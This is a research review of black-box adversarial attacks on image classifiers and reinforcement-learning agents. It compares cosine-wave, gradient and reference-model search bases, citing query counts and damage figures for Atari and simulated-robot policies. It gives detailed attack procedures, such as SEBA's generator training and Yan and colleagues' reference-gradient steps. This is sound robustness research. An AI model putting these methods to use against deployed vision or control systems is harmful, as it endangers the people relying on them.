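Their perturbations also contain frequencies outside the chosen set when the budget is per pixel. The attack takes the sign of the filtered gradient, which adds high frequencies by turning a smooth wave into a pattern with sharp edges. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker can scale the filtered gradient instead, which adds no new frequencies.

Sharma and colleagues left open whether networks are inherently hard to protect against low-frequency perturbations or whether adversarial training includes too few of them. Maiya and colleagues' experiments favour the second explanation, because networks trained on low-frequency perturbations became robust to low-frequency attacks on all three datasets. A defender who expects a DCT attack can include it in training.

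### Query counts in 2026

Later attacks need far fewer queries than SimBA-DCT. *Square Attack* (2019) repeatedly adds coloured squares of varying size and position and keeps those that help. In its own $\ell_2$ comparison on ResNet-50, it averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 563 on the images where all the compared attacks succeeded.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares SimBA and Square Attack with a new attack, RIBA. RIBA takes its optimiser from reinforcement learning but attacks classifiers. For each image, the attacker trains a small critic to predict how well a perturbation will work, then uses the critic to choose the next perturbation to try. The table gives median queries for successful attacks, with success rates in brackets. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05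 on ImageNet, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Victim | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 116 (99.8%) | 67 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 1,021 (84.8%) | 31 (99.6%) | 66 (99.2%) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 690 (80.4%) | 102 (99.9%) | 79 (100%) |

Square Attack needs fewer queries on average than RIBA on both ImageNet models. These figures are for attacks that limit how much each pixel can change, so they are not directly comparable with SimBA-DCT's median of 582 queries. Still, an attacker who sees a classifier's scores can now often succeed in fewer than 100 queries.

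Neither of the leading attacks uses cosine waves, but RIBA does confine its search on ImageNet. There, Krone and colleagues optimise a 32 × 32 pixel perturbation and enlarge it to the size of the photograph, mainly to save computation. Sharma and colleagues had found that shrinking and enlarging a perturbation gave much the same results as a low-frequency mask, so much of the benefit may come from using coarse patterns, whether or not they are cosines.

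Attackers who see only the final label still use waves directly. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that low-frequency sine and cosine waves succeeded much more often than random vectors against ResNet-50 within 1,000 queries. *Triangle Attack* (2021) searches among low-frequency DCT coefficients, as does one variant of *QEBA*. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use the DCT only to choose a starting direction in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). They measure which frequencies are strong in the clean image, draw the direction from those statistics without querying the victim, and then refine it by flipping the signs of whole regions. Starting this way saves early queries without restricting where the search can end.

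### Small objects

Every pattern in the low-frequency block covers the whole image. The attacker can combine several patterns so that they reinforce one another in one place and largely cancel elsewhere, but the shortest wavelength in the block limits how narrow the result can be.

Low-frequency patterns represent small objects poorly, as the white 2 × 2 ball from the earlier hypothetical game shows. Suppose the stand-in depends only on the ball's brightness, so that its gradient is the same for the ball's 12 values and zero everywhere else. Averaged over the ball's positions, the 192 patterns at a ratio of 1/8 capture about 6% of the gradient's squared length, roughly four times as much as a random basis of the same size. But the captured part is a blob about 17 pixels across with fainter ripples around it, and about 94% of that part's squared length lies outside the ball.

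Making the ball appear one pixel further to the right is harder. The attacker has to darken the column of pixels at the ball's left edge and brighten the column just beyond its right edge, only two pixels away. If the gradient has this pattern, the block captures about 0.25% of it, a sixth of what a random basis would capture.

A per-pixel budget makes the limit less severe, because changing the surrounding pixels doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the ball. A broad blob can change the ball's brightness by nearly the full $\varepsilon$. For the sideways shift, an unrestricted attacker can create a difference of $2\varepsilon$ between the two columns. The fastest wave in the block changes by at most about $0.67\varepsilon$ over that distance, so about a third of the effect remains.

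Some attackers confine each wave to a small part of the image by cutting the image into blocks and applying the DCT to each one. *SurFree* (2020), a label-only attack, uses the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG for this reason. It notes that a smaller search space speeds up progress at first but leads to a larger final perturbation. *AdvSplat* (2026), which attacks networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, keeps the low frequencies of each block to gain finer control over particular regions.

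In a 64 × 64 image, keeping only the constant pattern of each 8 × 8 block also gives 192 dimensions. The attacker can then brighten one block without changing the rest of the image. When the ball lies inside a single block, this basis captures 6.25% of the brightness gradient, almost the same as the full-image waves. It captures none of the gradient for a sideways shift within the block, because all 64 pixels have to change by the same amount.

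## Image frequencies and reinforcement-learning policies

Several experiments have measured how Atari agents respond to different image frequencies, and another tested standard image attacks on simulated robots. None clearly searched for perturbations inside a DCT basis, so the results suggest what such an attack might exploit but not how much it would reduce the agent's reward.

### The smallest change that alters an action

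*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared two kinds of agent in the Atari games RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway: an ordinary double DQN, which is a common variant of the DQN, and SA-DDQN. SA-DDQN had extra training, devised by Zhang and colleagues, to keep its preferred action stable when no pixel changes by more than 1/255. For both agents, Korkmaz used Carlini and Wagner's method to find the smallest perturbation that changed the preferred action, with every pixel change below 1/255. Such perturbations existed even for SA-DDQN, so its training does not protect every frame.

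Korkmaz then applied a Fourier transform, which like the DCT splits an image into waves, and added up the squared strength of the waves at each frequency. In all three games, the perturbations for SA-DDQN were more concentrated at low frequencies than those for the ordinary agent. Korkmaz plots this result as curves but gives no number for the size of the shift. Maiya and colleagues similarly found that the gradients of CIFAR-10 classifiers moved towards low frequencies after adversarial training.

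The search ran over all pixels, not inside a DCT basis, but it bears on how well such a basis would work. If the network is roughly linear around a frame, the shortest perturbation that switches the agent from one action to another points along the gradient of the difference between the two actions' values. The fraction of the perturbation's squared length inside the low-frequency block then roughly equals the block's captured gradient share $\rho$. Korkmaz does not calculate this fraction. The 1/255 limit also excludes frames where switching the action takes a larger perturbation, which probably removes more frames for SA-DDQN than for the ordinary agent.

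A second test in the same study complicates the picture. Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much value the agent would lose, in the true situation, by taking the action it then preferred. Squaring the sum of these losses and dividing by the sum of their squares gives an effective number of sensitive pixels, which equals $n$ if $n$ pixels matter equally and the rest not at all. Korkmaz's figures imply the following numbers, out of 7,056 pixels:

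| Game | Ordinary agent | SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The adversarially trained agents were therefore sensitive to far fewer pixels. Smooth waves cannot change only a few pixels, so this result gives less reason to expect a low-frequency attack to work than the Fourier curves do. The two tests also differ in scale, because blackening a bright pixel changes it by much more than 1/255.

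The ordinary RoadRunner agent was most sensitive to changes in a part of the image that it can never visit. Policies can evidently react to areas that don't matter for play, so an attacker can exploit more of the image than in the earlier hypothetical game, where the policy ignored the decorative panels.

### Compression, blur, rotation and brightness

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested image changes that require no access to the policy, including DCT-based compression artefacts, a median blur, a small rotation, and a change of brightness and contrast. The table compares these with perturbations optimised by Carlini and Wagner's method. Each figure is the percentage of the possible loss in score, averaged over ten runs, where 100 means that the agent fell from its normal score to the lowest the game allows.

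| Game | Optimised | DCT artefacts | Blur | Rotation | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 98.2 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| JamesBond | 45.1 | 88.4 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 91.3 |
| Pong | 99.5 | 96.2 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Riverraid | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 95.1 |
| TimePilot | 56.7 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 66.3 |

In BankHeist and Pong, every change brings the agent close to the minimum score, so these games cannot be used to rank the changes. The differences in TimePilot are smaller than the standard errors, which range from 15 to 27 points. Compression did more harm than the optimised perturbations in JamesBond and less in Riverraid. The JamesBond figure for the optimised perturbations has a standard error of 23 points.

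The optimised attack is also a fairly weak baseline, because it searches for the smallest change that makes the agent prefer a different action, which may not be a worse one. The table therefore does not show that fixed changes match an attack designed to minimise reward.

Compression produces the perturbation $\delta_t = C(o_t) - o_t$, where $C$ is the compression procedure. Once the attacker has set the compression level, the frame fully determines $\delta_t$, so there are no weights $\alpha$ to adjust. The experiment tests whether the policy is sensitive to one particular change per frame, whereas a search inside a DCT basis would try many combinations of waves and keep the most harmful. Korkmaz used different settings for different games, however, such as a rotation of 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot. If the scores guided those choices, they amount to a very small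 search.

The compression result is also weak support for a low-frequency basis. Compression mainly discards high frequencies, so the perturbation it introduces is largely the image's own high-frequency content with the sign reversed. Korkmaz's Fourier analysis of Riverraid frames is consistent with this, since compression lowered the energy at high frequencies while the optimised perturbations raised it. An agent that fails on compressed frames may need the fine detail that compression removes.

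The brightness experiment comes closer to a DCT attack. Adding the same amount to every pixel perturbs the image along a single cosine pattern, the constant one, except at pixels already too bright to take the full increase. Korkmaz varied this amount and found that increases between 3.1 and 20 brightness levels nearly wiped out the scores of adversarially trained agents but hardly affected ordinary ones. The experiment varies one weight by hand and keeps it fixed throughout an episode, so it is not a search of the usual kind. But it shows that a single low-frequency pattern can defeat some agents with smaller pixel changes than CIVA's limit of 24 levels.

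Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training makes agents less robust to natural changes. However, SA-DDQN's guarantee covers changes of one brightness level, and the damaging range starts at about three. The results for blur also conflict with Korkmaz's conclusion. In BankHeist, blur caused 98.3% of the possible loss for the ordinary agent and only 0.3% for SA-DDQN, but 98.5% for RADIAL, another form of adversarial training.

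### How sensitive directions change during play

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looks for one direction that many frames have in common. At each frame, the method computes the gradient $g_i$ of a loss that rises as the agent becomes less likely to choose its preferred action. It then averages over $n$ frames,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top ,$$

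and takes the leading eigenvector of $M$. Among all single patterns of length 1, this one captures the most squared gradient over those frames. The method resembles PCA, but it works on gradients instead of images and does not subtract their average. An attacker could use the resulting pattern as a one-dimensional basis. Korkmaz uses it only to diagnose weaknesses, without searching in any basis.

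In RoadRunner, BankHeist, Pong and Freeway, adversarial training moved the sensitive direction to different parts of the picture and concentrated it in small areas. Its Fourier spectrum became more even and changed orientation, instead of simply moving towards low frequencies. This does not contradict the 2021 result, because that study examined a separate perturbation for each frame. The more even spectrum fits the finding that few pixels matter, since a pattern confined to a few pixels contains many frequencies.

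Korkmaz also measured how well the direction from one set of frames fits another set. A score of 1 means that the direction captures as much of the second set's squared gradient as the best single direction for that set would. The table gives the scores of directions from three kinds of play, measured on frames from a separate, unaltered run.

| Game | Another unaltered run | Under Carlini and Wagner's attack | With compressed frames |
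|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

In Freeway, one pattern fits almost equally well from run to run. In Pong, even two unaltered runs have rather different leading directions, and the resemblance almost disappears under attack. A basis computed from clean play can therefore go out of date once the attack starts. A cosine basis does not have this problem, but the share of the gradient it captures can still change. The scores compare a pattern only with the best single pattern, so they do not give $\rho$. A basis with dozens of patterns might be more stable.

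The 2024 study is only a partial check on Korkmaz's earlier work, because it has the same author and uses similar agents. All three studies use DQN variants playing Atari, so they don't show how policies with memory, or policies that control robots, respond to different frequencies.

### SimBA and Square Attack against simulated robots

In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran several classifier attacks on agents that control simulated robots from images. They trained the agents on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each observation has 84 × 84 pixels in three colour channels, or 21,168 values, and every attack could change each value by up to 8/255. The table gives the average return over ten random seeds.

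| Task | No attack | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | SimBA | Square Attack | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 183 | 52 | 183 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 439 | 69 | 752 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 134 | 33 | 258 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 332 | 2.7 | 871 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 652 | 1.3 |
| Image distance (FID) | – | 109 | 111 | 78 | 118 | 62 |
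| Victim queries per step | – | 20 | 20 | 400 | 202 | 0 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, using a classifier's internal features. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

SimBA did more damage than Square Attack on every task, although Square Attack is stronger on classifiers. SimBA had twice as many queries, but the reversal still suggests that rankings from classifiers are a poor guide to attacks on agents. SimBA also beat PGD on four tasks, even though PGD had the victim's gradient and the same pixel budget. PGD should be at least as good at minimising the same proxy objective, so the two attacks may have minimised different objectives, or PGD's settings may have been poor.

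It is unclear whether SimBA searched among single pixels or cosine waves. Huang, Jin and colleagues list it among attacks that "directly perturb pixels", and their main text does not mention the DCT, which suggests the pixel version. But they use the same phrase for all four image attacks. In the pixel version, each query tests a change to at most one colour value, so 400 queries can alter at most 400 of the 21,168 values, or 1.9%. It would be surprising if such a sparse perturbation did more harm than PGD, which can change every value by the same maximum amount. Cosine waves would explain SimBA's greater harm, because each one covers the whole image, but so would carrying changes over from one frame to the next.

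SimBA usually works by lowering the probability of the correct class, so it would have needed adapting for a robot policy, which outputs continuous movements and has no such class. Even if the attack did use cosine waves, the experiment cannot show what the choice of basis contributed, because it has no pixel version for comparison.

### Replacing the search with a generator

SEBA trains a network, the generator, to turn an observation into a perturbation that need not lie in a linear subspace. The attacker searches over the generator's weights in advance. During play, a single pass through the generator produces each perturbation, so the attacker needs no new search or queries to the victim at each frame.

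Training alternates between two stages of 5,000 steps, repeated 20 times:

1. The attacker freezes the generator, lets the victim act on perturbed images, and trains a "shadow" critic to estimate the reward that follows.
2. The attacker freezes this critic and trains the generator to produce images that the critic rates as bad for the victim. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell altered images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards less conspicuous changes.

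The attacker also trains a model of the environment that predicts the next images and rewards, and uses it to generate extra experience. Without this model, the attack was about as strong but needed 800,000 real environment steps instead of 160,000.

The shadow critic partly avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues identified with attacks through a victim's own critic. It learns from the rewards the victim earns while seeing altered images, so it can learn that an image that looks dangerous does no harm if the victim still acts well. When Huang, Jin and colleagues trained it on clean images instead, the victim's return under attack rose from 36 to 118 on Walker Walk and from 1.6 to 19 on Cheetah Run.

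SEBA uses 800,000 victim queries in training, as many as SimBA uses in 2,000 steps of play. PA-AD and OPTIMAL, two methods that train an attacking agent, use about four million queries each and do less damage than SEBA on all five tasks. The agent's action in both methods is the perturbation itself, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm has to explore about 20,000 dimensions, even with the same generator architecture as SEBA.

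On Atari, SEBA lowered the score from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien, using 400,000 victim queries in training. PA-AD, which had access to the victim's gradients, lowered the scores further, to 6, −21 and 443. Huang, Jin and colleagues call the victim a PPO agent in their overview but a Rainbow agent, a DQN variant, in their results.

Some of the white-box baselines look weak. Two older gradient attacks left the Pong agent with scores of 14 and 15, whereas PGD had reduced the score of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary DQN to −21 with a budget of only 1/255. The victims differ, but SEBA's lead over gradient attacks may be partly due to how those attacks were set up.

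### Correlated frames and accumulated harm

Because an agent can often recover from a single wrong action, the harm from an attack depends on how the agent's mistakes are spread over time. Suppose a Pong agent misses the ball only if it moves wrongly on ten consecutive frames. If an attack changes each action independently with probability 0.9, all ten go wrong 35% of the time, compared with 0.1% of the time if the probability is 0.5.

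Consecutive frames look alike, however, so a fixed basis that works on one frame will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, the attack succeeds on all ten frames or on none, and a 50% success rate per frame makes the agent miss half of the balls. Two attacks can therefore change the same proportion of actions but reduce the reward by very different amounts. A comparison of PCA and DCT bases on agents would have to measure returns, because ranking the bases by their success rate on separate frames could give the wrong order.

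Similar frames might also reduce the number of queries a black-box DCT attack needs. An attacker with a block of 192 waves could measure the victim's response to 16 of them at each frame, renewing every measurement every 12 frames. This would work only if the victim's sensitivity changed slowly. Korkmaz (2024) found that the size of the gradient varied much more over time for adversarially trained agents than for ordinary ones in RoadRunner and Freeway, so old measurements might be inaccurate. The attacker would also need a copy of the policy to query, because a policy playing the game receives each frame only once.

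Other attacks exploit time by choosing when to act or what to aim for:

- Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the agent's value function to decide when to inject a perturbation, so that the attack needed fewer of them.
- *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) changes only a few pixels in selected frames of Atari games, in the extreme case a single pixel. It confines the search to pixels and not waves.
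- *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a test in which one random perturbation stays in place for all frames, which removes the need for a search at each step.
- *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) first trains a deceptive policy to find behaviour that earns as little reward as possible, and then perturbs the images to make the victim imitate it.

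An attacker could combine any of these ideas with a cosine basis. Imitating a harmful policy seems especially useful because it gives successive perturbations a common goal. SEBA can also steer an agent in this way. In a separate test, it pushed one chosen part of the robot's movement into a narrow target range on 91% to 99% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 37% to 77% for PGD.

### Searches for a DCT attack on an agent

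Four searches of arXiv up to October 2026, including one for attacks on robot policies since 2025, found no attack that searches only over the DCT coefficients of an agent's images. The searches did not cover news or the wider web, so such an attack may exist elsewhere.

Recent work on robots applies the DCT to movement over time. *FreqPolicy* (2025) uses it on sequences of actions, so that low frequencies describe the overall movement and high frequencies add detail. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) removes the highest frequencies from recorded robot movements, then replays the filtered movements to see which frequencies the task needs. Neither method alters the robot's visual input.

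*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) comes closer, since it describes SimBA with either pixels or cosine waves. However, its attacks target the perception systems that interpret camera images in self-driving cars, not policies trained by reinforcement learning.

A direct test could use the MuJoCo agents in SEBA. It would run SimBA on the same five tasks, once with single pixels and once with low-frequency waves, at 400 queries per step and with the same score to minimise. The results would show how much more reward the agent loses when the search uses the cosine basis instead of pixels.

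## Bases built from gradients, and how they compare with PCA and DCT on classifiers

An attacker can apply the algebra of PCA to gradients instead of images. The columns of the data matrix are then a network's gradients $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ at $n$ images, and the leading singular vectors are the patterns to which the network responds most strongly, whether or not the images vary along them. If the attacker scales each gradient to length 1 and does not subtract the average gradient, Dohmatob and colleagues' theory implies that no basis of the same size captures a larger average gradient share on those images than these singular vectors do.

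Attackers can build a search basis from the gradients of the victim or of reference models. Researchers have compared these bases with random directions and cosine waves, but only on image classifiers.

### Normals to the victim's decision boundary

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images. To explain why such patterns exist, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class for each of many images. The shortest perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it is normal to the boundary and parallel to the gradient of the difference between two class scores. They scaled each of these normals to length 1 and computed the SVD of the set.

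For CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the singular values fell much faster than those of random vectors, so the normals at different images share a limited number of directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew one random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used for the SVD. Its length was 2,000, with pixel values running to 255, or about 4% of the length of a typical image. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of the images. A random vector of the same length from the full space fooled it on 10%, and their optimised universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

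A rough calculation shows that this takes little alignment. With about 150,000 pixel values, a random vector of length 2,000 typically moves an image only about 5 units along the normal to the decision boundary. A random vector of the same length from the 100-pattern span moves it about $2{,}000\sqrt{\rho/100} = 200\sqrt{\rho}$ units, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the normal's squared length that the span captures. The boundary is typically about 50 units away, so $\rho$ needs to be about 6%. A random basis of 100 patterns would capture 0.07%. The 38% success rate can't be used to calculate $\rho$, however, because the 10% success rate of random vectors shows that some images lie much closer to the boundary than 50 units.

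The 38% comes from choosing the 100 weights at random. An attacker who adjusted them for each image would do better, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not run that search. They made their universal perturbation with a different procedure, which works through a set of images. For each image that still gets its original label, it adds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, then cuts the total back to the budget. When they repeated this on another network, GoogLeNet, with the images shuffled, the resulting patterns were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.1, so that network is vulnerable in more than one direction.

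Universal perturbations also carry over between networks. With a limit of 10 brightness levels per pixel, a pattern computed on one of six ImageNet classifiers fooled each of the other five on 39% to 74% of images. This is encouraging for an attacker with only reference models, but the experiment tested finished perturbations, not the 100-pattern basis.

### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

A hidden layer offers another way to find sensitive directions. Let $h(x)$ be the layer's output and $H(x)$ its Jacobian, the matrix that lists how each hidden unit changes with each pixel value. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the layer by about $H(x)\delta$. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for the pattern that disturbs a layer most across a batch of images:

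$$\max_{\delta} \sum_j \|H(x_j)\delta\|_{10}^{10} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \varepsilon .$$

The exponent of 10 gives most weight to the units that change most. With an exponent of 2 and an $\ell_2$ budget, the solution would be the leading singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked vertically.

For one layer of the classifier VGG-19 and 64 images, the stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid storing it by repeating four steps:

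1. Multiply the stacked Jacobian by the current pattern, which automatic differentiation can do without writing the matrix out.
2. Raise the size of each entry to the ninth power and keep its sign.
3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobian, which gives one number per pixel value.
4. Replace each number by its sign and scale the result to the budget.

The singular-vector method needs far fewer images than the procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but its highest fooling rate is lower. With 64 images and a limit of 10 brightness levels per pixel, its best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. Using only 16 images still gave 56% on VGG-19. In the same study, the procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only about 20% with 128 images. It had reached 78% on VGG-19 at the same pixel limit, but with 10,000 images.

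Disturbing a layer strongly does not guarantee a wrong answer. In VGG-19, one later layer had a singular value of 3,064 and an earlier one 785, but the later layer's pattern fooled the network less often, on 52% of images instead of 60%. Part of the difference in singular values may just reflect the scale of each layer's outputs. The Jacobian also leaves out everything after the layer. By the chain rule, the victim's gradient is $g = H^\top k$, where $k$ measures how the stand-in $J$ depends on the hidden units. If $H$ has singular values $s_i$, with directions $v_i$ among the pixels and $a_i$ among the hidden units, then

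$$v_i^\top g = s_i \, a_i^\top k .$$

A large $s_i$ helps the attacker only if the rest of the network uses the features that the pattern disturbs. If $k$ points in a random direction, the first $r$ patterns capture roughly $\sum_{i \le r} s_i^2 / \sum_i s_i^2$ of the gradient's squared norm.

### An attack that needs only reference gradients

Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the victim's scores and can train some reference models. They use the reference gradients directly as patterns, without an SVD, and recompute them as the image changes. The attacker keeps a running estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient of the victim's loss, which rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Each round takes two queries:

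1. Pick one reference model at random, switch off a random part of it, and compute the gradient $u$ of its loss at the current altered image.
2. Form the directions $\hat g + \tau u$ and $\hat g - \tau u$, where $\tau$ is a fixed step size, and scale both to length 1.
3. Move the image a tiny distance along each direction and query the victim's loss.
4. Add a multiple of $u$ to $\hat g$, in proportion to the difference between the two losses. The multiple is negative if the second loss is higher.
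5. Change every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of $\hat g$, then clip the image to the budget and the valid range.

The table gives median queries for successful attacks, with failure rates in brackets. Bandits-TD is an earlier attack that also carries its gradient estimate from step to step and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

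| Victim | NES | Bandits-TD | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 1,300 (3.5%) | 266 (1.2%) | 60 (0.3%) |
| GDAS, CIFAR-10 | 800 (0%) | 128 (0%) | 58 (0%) |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,300 (5.1%) | 610 (1.2%) | 184 (0.7%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 800 (19.3%) | 222 (4.2%) | 96 (1.1%) |
| PNAS-Net, ImageNet | 1,300 (38.5%) | 552 (12.1%) | 160 (4.2%) |
| SENet, ImageNet | 900 (17.9%) | 300 (6.4%) | 66 (1.9%) |

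The CIFAR-10 attacker trained five older, simpler networks on only 2,000 images from outside the victim's training set. Switching off parts of these networks gives many different gradients from each one, and without this step the attack on the wide residual network failed on 9.6% of images. Adding more networks mattered less, since VGG-19 alone gave a median of 78 queries and a failure rate of 0.6%.

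The attack needs fewer queries when the reference models are better. When Yan and colleagues trained them on the victim's own 50,000 training images, the median number of queries fell to between 12 and 14. The attack also worked on a version of Inception-v3 trained to resist adversarial images, with a median of 96 queries compared with 270 for Bandits-TD, although none of the reference models had such training. Forcing a particular wrong answer took more queries, with a median of 690 on the wide residual network, compared with 1,510 for Bandits-TD.

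Yan and colleagues also compared reference gradients directly with random directions. They added the gradients of nine networks to the basis one by one and projected the victim's true gradient onto the result. The reference gradients left a smaller part of the true gradient outside the basis than the same number of random directions, and far fewer attacks failed. This supports the idea that alignment matters, but the random basis was a weak baseline because nine random directions capture on average 0.3% of a gradient with 3,072 entries. Yan and colleagues also recomputed the reference gradients at every step but kept the random directions fixed for each image.

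Neither comparison includes cosine waves or principal components of images. Yan and colleagues quote a 1.0% failure rate with 7,680 queries from Bhagoji and colleagues. That query count corresponds to ten steps with 384 random pixel groups, so the result does not come from Bhagoji and colleagues' PCA attack.

### Three search spaces on the same victim

*QEBA* gives the closest comparison between a gradient basis and a cosine basis, in a setting where the attacker sees only the victim's final label. It builds on HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which starts from an image of the wrong class that the attacker wants and moves it towards the original image while keeping the wrong label. At each step, the attacker adds each of 100 random vectors separately to an image on the decision boundary and records the victim's labels. The attacker then estimates the gradient by averaging the vectors, after flipping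 the sign of those that didn't produce the wanted label. Finally, the attacker takes a step along this estimate and returns to the boundary by binary search.

The three versions draw the random vectors from different search spaces, each with 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions:

- **QEBA-S** enlarges small random pictures of 56 × 56 pixels by smooth interpolation.
- **QEBA-F** mixes the lowest quarter of the DCT frequencies in each direction.
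- **QEBA-I** mixes the leading principal components of 280,000 gradients, each the average over five reference models.

A theorem in *QEBA* gives the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients. For $q$ perpendicular probes and very small steps, it is about $0.8\sqrt{\rho q/r}$. The square of this is about a third less than $\rho q/r$, the share recovered by an attacker who sees scores, because labels carry less information. *QEBA* uses $\rho$ for a ratio of lengths, which is $\sqrt{\rho}$ in the notation used here. Its reported value of 0.5 therefore means that the basis captures 25% of the gradient, four times the share a random basis captures. With 100 probes, this raises the expected cosine from 0.02 to 0.04. *QEBA* states 0.06, which does not follow from its formula.

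The tests used 50 pairs of ImageNet images and a ResNet-18 victim. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the attack got the mean squared change per pixel value below a threshold.

| Threshold and queries | HSJA, full space | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 5,000 queries | 16 | 40 | 42 | 36 |
| 0.001, 10,000 queries | 50 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| 0.001, 20,000 queries | 84 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
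| 0.0001, 10,000 queries | 6 | 32 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.0001, 20,000 queries | 28 | 70 | 66 | 68 |

All three search spaces clearly beat the full space, but their results in the table are too close to favor any one of them. Each pair of images accounts for two percentage points, so even the largest gap between them, 32% against 20%, is a difference of only six pairs. An attacker who trusted this result would choose the cosine waves or the interpolation, because they need no reference models.

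*QEBA* suggests that 280,000 gradients may be too few to find good components among 150,528 dimensions. Another possible reason is that the reference gradients come from ordinary images, while the attack needs gradients at altered images on the boundary. The figure of 280,000 is odd, because the gradients supposedly come from the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50,000 images.

Another possibility is that the gradient components are themselves close to cosine waves. Objects in photographs can appear almost anywhere, so the correlation between the gradients at two pixels may depend mainly on the distance and direction between them. A covariance matrix with this property has waves as its eigenvectors, apart from effects at the edges of the image. PCA of the gradients would then pick out the frequencies to which the networks are most sensitive. Maiya and colleagues found that these are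 low to middle frequencies for ImageNet classifiers. In a video game with a fixed layout, the correlations also depend on position, so the gradient components could differ more from cosine waves.

### EigenBA against cosine waves

*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) introduces EigenBA, which computes the Jacobian of a reference model's hidden layer at the current altered image and takes its leading singular vectors in pixel space. It tries these vectors one at a time, as SimBA does, then recomputes the Jacobian. Zhou and colleagues prove that these vectors are the most efficient choice on average if the attacker knows nothing about how the victim's output depends on the hidden features.

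Trans-FGM, a baseline in the paper, uses the same reference model but takes the gradient of one randomly chosen hidden unit at a time. The table gives the mean number of queries over all images, with the mean $\ell_2$ length of successful perturbations in brackets. The ImageNet attacker used a ResNet-18 to attack a ResNet-50. The CIFAR-10 attacker used a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

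| Attack | ImageNet, any wrong answer | ImageNet, chosen answer | CIFAR-10, any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA (pixels) | 1,519 (3.96) | 6,719 (8.42) | 471 (0.58) |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,056 (3.08) | 5,437 (6.61) | 440 (0.58) |
| Trans-FGM | 843 (3.65) | 5,867 (8.20) | 135 (0.52) |
| EigenBA | 518 (3.62) | 4,140 (7.93) | 99 (0.47) |

On CIFAR-10, EigenBA needs less than a quarter of SimBA-DCT's queries and makes smaller changes, so it is clearly better there. On ImageNet it makes larger changes, which give it an advantage in queries. As in SimBA, $n$ accepted steps of size $\eta$ give a perturbation of length $\eta\sqrt{n}$. If each step lowers the stand-in in proportion to $\eta$, the number of steps needed for a fixed drop is inversely proportional to the square of that length. If SimBA-DCT took steps large enough to make its perturbations as long as EigenBA's, it would need about 770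 queries to cause any wrong answer and 3,800 to cause a chosen one. EigenBA would keep a smaller lead in the first case and lose its lead in the second. This adjustment is crude, partly because failed attacks count as 10,000 queries, but it shows that the ImageNet results do not establish which basis is better.

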